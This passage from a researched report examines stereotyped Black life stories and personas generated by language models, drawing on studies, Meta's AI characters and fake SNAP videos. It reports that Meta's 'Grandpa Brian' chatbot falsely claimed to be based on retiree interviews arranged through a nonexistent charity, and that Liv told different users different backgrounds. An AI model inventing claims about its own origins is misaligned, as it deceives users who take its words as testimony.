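In all five models, surnames and the interview format reduced the number of marked words. They also made Black personas less likely to use words about resilience. Descriptions usually became more varied too, though less consistently for Gemma and the largest Llama model.

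Nonbinary, Hispanic and Middle Eastern personas tended to have more marked words and less variety than Black personas. On the survey questions, Black personas' answers were closer to those of real respondents than any other racial group's.

The largest models did worse than the smallest. Llama-3.3-70B and Gemma-3-27B used the most marked words and had the least variety, while OLMo-2-7B did best. These two larger models also matched real survey answers less well than random answers did. In 88 percent of cases, Llama-3.3-70B gave a single answer a probability above 99.9 percent, even though people in any group disagree. This is an extreme form of the narrowing that preference tuning could cause. But the five models also differ in their data and tuning, so the result doesn't show that making a model larger makes it more stereotyped.

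Dunlap and McCoy's prompt also mentions an interview and still produced the stock narrative, but it differs from the interview format that Lutz and colleagues tested. In that format, the persona states a race in reply to an interviewer's question. Dunlap and McCoy instead assigned the role directly with an explicit racial label and used the interview only as the setting.

The studies also measured different things. A model could stop using the word "resilience" and still write stories with drug dealers on every corner. Nobody appears to have requested full life stories in both formats, so it isn't clear whether the interview format would change the plot.

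### Changing the prompt

Replacing the racial label with a name is the easiest remedy to try. Wang and colleagues found that first names often helped, though not for every model. But a model may not connect the name with a Black American. Lutz and colleagues found that some surnames common among Black Americans produced French personas, including a Mr. Jeanbaptiste who loved history and lived in Paris. Names may therefore appear to reduce stereotyping partly because some of the characters are no longer Black Americans.

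Another approach is to give the model more detail about the person, but this can backfire if a model supplies the detail. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch*, generated about a million personas with six open models. The simplest personas contained only census facts, such as age, sex, race and state. In richer versions, models added income and occupation, then political views and leisure interests. For the richest, a model wrote a free-form description of the whole person.

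The more of the persona a model had written, the less its simulated votes resembled real election results. In one simulation of the 2024 presidential election, the personas with free-form descriptions voted Democratic in every state. The descriptions also became more positive as they got longer. They were full of words like "proud", "family" and "community", and noticeably lacked words about difficulties.

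Details are more likely to help if they come from outside the model. A writer who needs 100 Black narrators could take birth years, households and parents' occupations from real records and have the model write stories based on them. Separate statistics for each fact aren't enough, because combining them at random creates improbable people, such as someone who earns $500,000 a year but can't afford health insurance. Real records would determine who lived in each household, but the model could still add stereotyped details such as sirens.

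Excerpts from real interviews might give models better examples of how people talk about their lives, but the early evidence isn't encouraging. De Timmerman and colleagues gave models five real turns from a CORAAL conversation, and the continuations still contained little AAE and closely resembled one another. In Aich and colleagues' study, transcripts of Black speakers changed the models' opinions but didn't remove the stereotyped language. Neither study used a complete life story, which would at least show the model a different plot. But a single example could also become a new template, with the same details repeated for every narrator.

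### Changing how the model chooses

Users can raise a model's temperature to make less probable tokens more likely to appear. Sampling at temperature *T* raises each token's probability to the power of 1/*T* and rescales the results to add up to 1. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged.

Raising the temperature does little if the model is already nearly certain. If the model gives one plot option a probability of 99 percent and the only alternative 1 percent, then at a temperature of 1.5 the first still has a probability of about 96 percent. The higher temperature also affects every other word, so the prose may become strange long before the plot becomes varied. Thennal D K and Hatzel found that neither higher temperatures nor telling models what to avoid meaningfully reduced the sameness of stories.

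In verbalized sampling, the user asks the model for several answers at once, with a probability for each, and then draws one at random according to those probabilities. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* gives the example of asking for five jokes about coffee. For life stories, a user could request five outlines and choose one to expand, but all five might still describe hard childhoods and differ only in the sport. The stated probabilities also may not match how common such lives are.

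### Changing the training

Better tuning would address the suspected cause more directly. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) surveys methods that reward good but unusual answers, or that train a model on many acceptable answers to the same request. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse* found that further training can bring the variety of a model's writing closer to that of a chosen set of human texts. For life stories, that set is hard to choose. A model trained on the HistoryMakers interviews, for example, would probably keep writing about distinguished careers.

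Few researchers have tried this kind of training on fiction. In *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding*, Liu, Joshi and Dawson (2026) surveyed work that applies narrative theory to language models. They found that studies of story generation relied almost entirely on prompting and that there was no established method for training models to tell stories.

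Dunlap and McCoy, like Deas and colleagues, want training data that represents Black speakers better. More authentic AAE in that data should help models understand people who speak it, but may not change the stories much. De Timmerman and colleagues found that Gemini with reasoning was very good at recognising features of AAE but used them the least, so its information about the dialect evidently didn't carry over into its writing. They also cite evidence that the scoring models companies use in preference tuning rate AAE responses lower, which could cancel the benefit of better training data.

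The small amount of text is another obstacle. CORAAL has fewer than 300 interviews, while a pretraining corpus may have billions of documents. Judging by the lighthouse stories, a few hundred life stories would probably have more influence in tuning data than in pretraining data.

Any of these remedies could seem to work by making the stories bland. A model could avoid marked words entirely by giving every Black narrator the same life it gives a white narrator, with no Black church, no segregated school and no encounter with racism. The cheerful personas that Li and colleagues generated show how easily a model can leave out hardship.

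Using real recordings also raises the question of consent. Deas and colleagues warn that collecting more AAE without the consent and involvement of its speakers could endanger their privacy. A girl who explained the rules of jacks to a linguist in 1968 couldn't have agreed to let the recording train a chatbot, because nobody trained chatbots then. Other speakers described relatives and neighbours who never agreed to be in a recording. Researchers could instead pay people for new interviews and tell them the purpose, but they would also have to explain that removing a story from a trained model is much harder than deleting a recording.

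## Whom do the stories affect, and what do Black Americans say of them?

Any harm a generated life story does comes from how it portrays Black people, not from denying anyone a job or a loan. Researchers call this representational harm. The people harmed may never see the story. For example, a sociologist who interviews simulated Black fathers instead of real ones will still draw conclusions about real Black fathers.

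No survey seems to have asked Black Americans what they think of whole generated life stories. Their published comments are about related things, such as AI characters, fake videos and short passages of generated African American English.

### Simulated research participants

In 2024, Kapania and colleagues interviewed qualitative researchers, who wrote 44 descriptions of imaginary participants for GPT-4-turbo to play. Fourteen of the descriptions specified a race or ethnicity. One researcher, who studied Black creators on YouTube, thought the model caricatured them. It chose stereotypically Black-sounding names when the topic involved Black history. Another, who studied artists, noticed "Black history tropes like representation and freedom" that she thought wouldn't resonate with a Black artist in the Southeast. None of these complaints concerned absent fathers or dangerous streets, but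 those subjects are unlikely to come up in an interview about making videos.

A third researcher, called Cameron in the study, got answers closer to the stock narrative. She had the model play a low-income Latina from Texas, the first in her family to go to college, who had just won a place at an Ivy League university. Then she removed the personal details and asked again. The model described the student with no stated background as having prepared early, with plenty of resources and a supportive family, but when it played the Latina student, it focused on what her community lacked. Cameron had specified that this student was poor, so the model didn't invent the poverty, and the comparison can't separate the effect of ethnicity from that of income. But the model left out her community's strengths, which the prompt hadn't ruled out.

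Researchers who know a community well may notice these stereotypes, but one interviewee pointed out that outsiders might not. Outsiders are also probably the most tempted to simulate people they have trouble recruiting. The researchers also found that the model rarely disputed the premise of a question, whereas their human participants often did. Asked how he coped without a father, a simulated man may simply describe how he coped, when a real man could reply that his father lived around the corner.

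A more cautious proposal is to use simulated people only for practice. In *Inspectable LLM-Simulated Participants for Qualitative Interview Rehearsal*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) built a system in which GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 play interviewees whose profiles come from published research. Twenty-one qualitative researchers tried out their interview questions on it. The practice was often useful. One researcher, who was studying why people use AI for some tasks and not others, realised that the study should include people who avoid AI.

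Practicing on simulated interviewees can still affect the real interviews. One researcher expected to go into them "carrying some preset themes" from the simulation. If simulated Black interviewees kept bringing up missing fathers, a researcher might add a question about fathers, and the real transcripts would then mention fathers more often. Another researcher dismissed a surprising theme because it came from an AI. That is sensible for one odd answer, but a researcher who did it habitually would discard the details that depart from the stock narrative and keep the ones that fit it.

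Some of the 21 researchers worried about stereotypes, but the study wasn't about race and didn't test for them. All 21 used generative AI in their research, but only three had used a model to simulate participants or personas before. It is reasonable to fear that stereotyped answers could lead to false published findings about Black Americans, but neither study documents a case of this.

### Liv and Grandpa Brian

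Some generated Black characters have had a public audience. Meta created 28 AI characters in 2023, and many attracted few users, according to a column archived by the AI Incident Database. One of the 28 was Liv, whose Instagram profile described a "Proud Black queer momma of 2 & truth-teller". In January 2025 Karen Attiah, a Black columnist at the Washington Post, asked it questions.

Attiah described the conversation in NPR's *Why critics say Meta's chatbot is 'digital blackface'* (2025). Liv's answers gave it an African American father from Georgia and a white mother with Polish and Irish roots. When Attiah asked how Liv celebrated its African American heritage, the answer listed Juneteenth, Kwanzaa, and its mother's famous collard greens and fried chicken. The collard greens seem to have come from the word "Black" and not from the family just described, although a white mother could certainly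 cook them.

Other users were posting their own conversations with Liv at the same time, and Attiah saw that it had told some of them it came from an Italian American family and others that it had Ethiopian and Italian roots. This is almost the reverse of a stock narrative, in which many characters share one life. Either pattern could arise when a model has to invent a past that nobody has written for it, but Meta hasn't published Liv's instructions, so it's unclear whether Liv had to do this. The evidence is a handful of conversations that users chose to share, so it doesn't show how often the story changed.

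Liv's stereotypes were about food and holidays, and the father in Attiah's conversation wasn't absent. Another Meta character was even further from the stock plot. Morrow (2025), in *Meta scrambles to delete its own AI accounts after backlash intensifies*, talked to "Grandpa Brian", a retired African American entrepreneur born in Harlem in 1938 to Caribbean immigrants. But a life story that avoids clichés can still mislead people who take it for testimony. The chatbot claimed that its developers had based Brian on interviews with 100 retirees, arranged through a charity that turned out not to exist.

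Liv also told Attiah that its creators included no Black people, and many reports repeated this. Attiah warned against relying on the chatbot's answer, and Brian's answers about its creators changed under questioning. Meta called the accounts an early experiment and said it was removing them because of a bug that stopped people from blocking them.

Attiah called Liv "digital blackface", a term for non-Black people creating Black characters online for attention or profit. Giving Liv a more believable childhood wouldn't answer that objection. Asked whether she wanted such characters to be diverse, Attiah said she would prefer humans. In November 2026, critics made the same charge against a lifelike avatar with the looks and mannerisms of a Black woman (Hill, 2026, *Critics Call Nuance Labs’ AI Avatar 'Emma' Digital Blackface*).

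### Companions with a chosen race

AI companions are chatbots that people use for friendship, comfort or romance, and users can give them a race. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Stereotypically Yours*, tested how three small models play such characters. They prompted each model with a race, gender, age and income, and had it fill in a standard questionnaire about aggression, with statements such as "I can't help getting into arguments when people disagree with me." Scores can range from 29 to 145. These are the averages for Black and white personas:

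| Model | Black personas | White personas | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 100.5 | 96.9 | 3.6 |
| Qwen 3.5-9B | 103.2 | 94.2 | 9.0 |
| Ministral-14B | 97.1 | 76.3 | 20.8 |

The three models portray Black personas in almost the same way but differ in how they portray white ones. Ministral's Black personas are the least aggressive of the three sets, yet it has the largest racial gap because its white personas are unusually mild. A company that checked only how its model portrays Black characters would miss the gap.

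GPT-5-nano looks almost neutral on average, but its racial gap was larger for women than for men. The Black men in its stories scored about one point higher than the white men, and the Black women scored about six points higher than the white women. That would fit the old stereotype of the angry Black woman, but the evidence is suggestive at best, because a joint test of whether the model's racial gaps differed by gender fell just short of significance.

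In all three models, low-income personas scored 8 to 13 points higher on aggression than middle-income ones. The prompts in this test stated the persona's income, whereas a life-story prompt usually leaves the model to choose it. A model that makes a Black narrator poor may also bring in its stereotypes about poor people. But nobody has checked whether these questionnaire scores predict anything about the stories a model writes.

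Wang, Shi and colleagues also interviewed 12 people who use AI companions. Five were Black or part Black, all of them men. Each participant chose a race for a companion and then talked to two versions of it. One had instructions to enact that race and bring it up naturally, and the other had instructions that its character had no specified race. Most participants preferred the version without a specified race, and some thought it was better at playing the race they had chosen, apparently because they were supplying the race themselves.

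The Black participants disagreed about what a Black companion should be like. One said that AI shouldn't contain stereotypes at all, but he was annoyed when his Black companion seemed too meek, because Black people "always want to defend themselves in all situations". Another expected little difference between races beyond "certain sports or some certain foods", though food was what Attiah objected to in Liv.

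The suggested opening questions probably encouraged talk of toughness. They came from the questionnaires on aggression and submissiveness, and one was whether the companion would use violence to protect its rights. The researchers chose them because race had hardly mattered in earlier trials, when people talked about ordinary things such as meeting at a party. Race may hardly matter in much everyday use either.

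An Asian participant thought companions could let users talk to people from particular groups. A stock life story could do harm in that use, because someone who knows few Black people might take a companion's invented childhood as typical of real ones. The study didn't follow users over time, so it can't show whether that happens.

### The food-benefit videos

Some people generate stereotypes of Black people on purpose. During the US government shutdown in autumn 2025, users made AI-generated videos of supposed recipients of food aid from the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP). According to KFF's *Fake AI-Generated Videos Perpetuate Stereotypes About SNAP Recipients*, most showed Black women arguing with shop staff, stealing groceries or boasting about living on benefits without working. Several got millions of views within days.

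In *AI Accounts Are Inventing Fake Black History and Teaching It to Millions*, the Black writer Kahlil Greene (2026) describes two of these women. One claimed to sell $2,000 of benefits every month, and the other complained about supporting seven children by seven men. Like the stock life story, the second woman's story has a missing father, but it portrays her poverty as a swindle, with no hard work or triumph to redeem it.

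These videos show that generated Black characters can pass for real people. According to TheWrap's *Fox News Digital Falls for AI Videos of Fake SNAP Beneficiaries’ Complaints*, Fox News Digital published an article under the headline "SNAP Beneficiaries Threaten to Ransack Stores Over Government Shutdown", then rewrote it after learning that the videos were fake. The videos aren't evidence of what a model invents when a prompt leaves the details open, because whoever made them presumably asked for the stereotype.

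About 42 million people receive SNAP. White Americans are the largest group, at 37 percent by Greene's figure, and more than half of recipient households with children also have earnings from work.

Rianna Walcott, of the Black Communication and Technology Lab, called the videos "outrage farming" in Axios' *Racist AI fakes are now a business* (2025), since some platforms pay people for the reactions their posts attract. OpenAI, whose Sora app made some of the clips, told Axios that it puts moving watermarks on videos and acts on misuse. Sora's rules ban slurs and graphic violence. A video of a woman calmly explaining how she sells her benefits breaks neither rule, and neither would a life story with an absent father and a basketball scholarship.

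Greene, who writes about Black history for a living, also complains that he pays researchers and fact-checkers while competing with accounts that can generate a week of invented Black history in an afternoon. He asks for subscriptions in the same article, so he has an interest in the argument, but invented history does cost less to produce than researched history. This difference could also affect the oral historians who record actual Black lives, because an interview takes hours to record and transcribe, while a model can write a plausible substitute in a minute.

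### Black Americans' views of generated speech

The largest study of Black Americans' reactions to generated text, *My LLM might Mimic AAE*, is fairly favourable to the models. Sandra Sandoval and colleagues recruited 228 Black Americans to judge short passages. Each passage began with something a real person had said or tweeted and continued with either that person's own words or a model's version. Without knowing which they were reading, participants rated whether the continuation sounded like something a Black American would say, whether it seemed to mock African American English (AAE), and whether it would offend them coming from a chatbot. They found the generated AAE about as authentic as the human AAE, and neither mocking nor offensive.

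Sandoval's study used GPT-4o-mini, a version of Llama 3, and Mixtral. The first two are the same as, or close relatives of, models that wrote hard childhoods for Dunlap and McCoy's interviewees. The two results are compatible, because a model that continues a real remark already has a subject. If a woman from Rochester is talking about her school, the model has to continue on that subject and doesn't need to invent parents for her. The models in Sandoval's study were also given two to five real examples first.

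Even a full life story might have passed this test, since readers can't recognise a stock plot from one example. They would have needed to read many stories by the same model and say whether the plots were repetitive, as well as whether they were offensive.

Sandoval and colleagues also surveyed 104 Black Americans about when a model should use AAE. Participants tended to want standard English for email and other formal uses. They were more open to AAE in casual settings, and many wanted an option to switch between the two. They found automatic detection of the user's dialect more acceptable in text messages than elsewhere. The participants were 34 years old on average and most had been to college, so older people and those with less schooling may feel differently. The survey covered which dialect a tool should use, not whether a model should ever play a Black person.

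People can also accept AAE in a transcript and dislike it from an assistant. In an earlier experiment that Wang, Shi and colleagues describe, AAE speakers preferred a model that used standard English to one that used AAE, and participants called the dialect versions "unnatural" and "a mockery". Those models were replying as assistants, whereas the models in Sandoval's study were finishing a Black speaker's sentence. This difference might explain the different reactions, although the experiments differed in other ways too.

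Basoah, Cunningham and colleagues (2025), in *Should AI Mimic People?*, heard similar discomfort from 13 Black Americans who used writing tools such as ChatGPT and the suggestions in Google Docs. Many valued the tools for making their writing sound more professional. But the software failed to recognise names and expressions common among Black Americans, and participants found some of its corrections hurtful. The general feeling, in one phrase, was that "it wasn't built for us".

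When the tools tried to write AAE, participants felt the software was making assumptions about them and wondered where those assumptions came from. The same question applies to a model that writes a childhood for someone described only as "African American." The tools could offend people by ignoring Black culture or by imitating it, so a model that is better at AAE might not please them.

The 13 participants are a narrow group. The lead researcher found them through his own social media accounts, group chats and university channels, and all but one were under 35. The interviewers also asked them to describe Black American culture before asking how well the tools matched it, which may have made them look harder for a mismatch. The study is good evidence that some Black users feel this way, but it can't be used to estimate how many do.

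### Do readers come to believe the stereotype?

Michael Huggins, of the racial justice group Color of Change, told Axios that a false image "still goes into their psyche" even when people know it is false. Axios also found commenters who had apparently turned against SNAP after watching the videos. One user knew that a video was fake but urged others to share it anyway because it supported their views about fraud. That user had evidently already made up their mind, and the same could be true of the other commenters, since the comments don't show what people believed before watching.

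Older experiments on human-made media support part of Huggins's claim. In a 1999 study, the political scientist Franklin Gilliam showed people a television news story about a mother on welfare and varied her race. White viewers who saw a Black mother expressed less support for welfare and more stereotypes about Black people. In 2000, the psychologists Melanie Green and Timothy Brock found that a gripping story shifted readers' beliefs by about the same amount whether they were told it was fiction or fact. Labeling a life story as written by a model might therefore do little to weaken its effect.

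At least one experiment has used AI-generated material. Moshe Glickman and Tali Sharot reported in 2024 that people who looked at AI-generated pictures of financial managers, most of them white men, were then more likely to pick a white man from a set of faces as the probable manager. The experiment used pictures of people in one occupation and measured quick judgements soon after viewing, so it doesn't show how long such an effect lasts.

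No published experiment seems to have tested how generated life stories of Black Americans affect readers, and the effects may differ from those of the welfare story. Gilliam's viewers saw a woman who needed public money, whereas the stock narrator works hard, succeeds and comes back to help. Readers might therefore like Black people more but assume that most grew up poor and fatherless. They might also conclude that anyone with enough determination can escape poverty, and see less need for the kind of public help that Moynihan wanted. An experiment that asked only how warmly readers feel towards Black Americans would miss these changes in belief.
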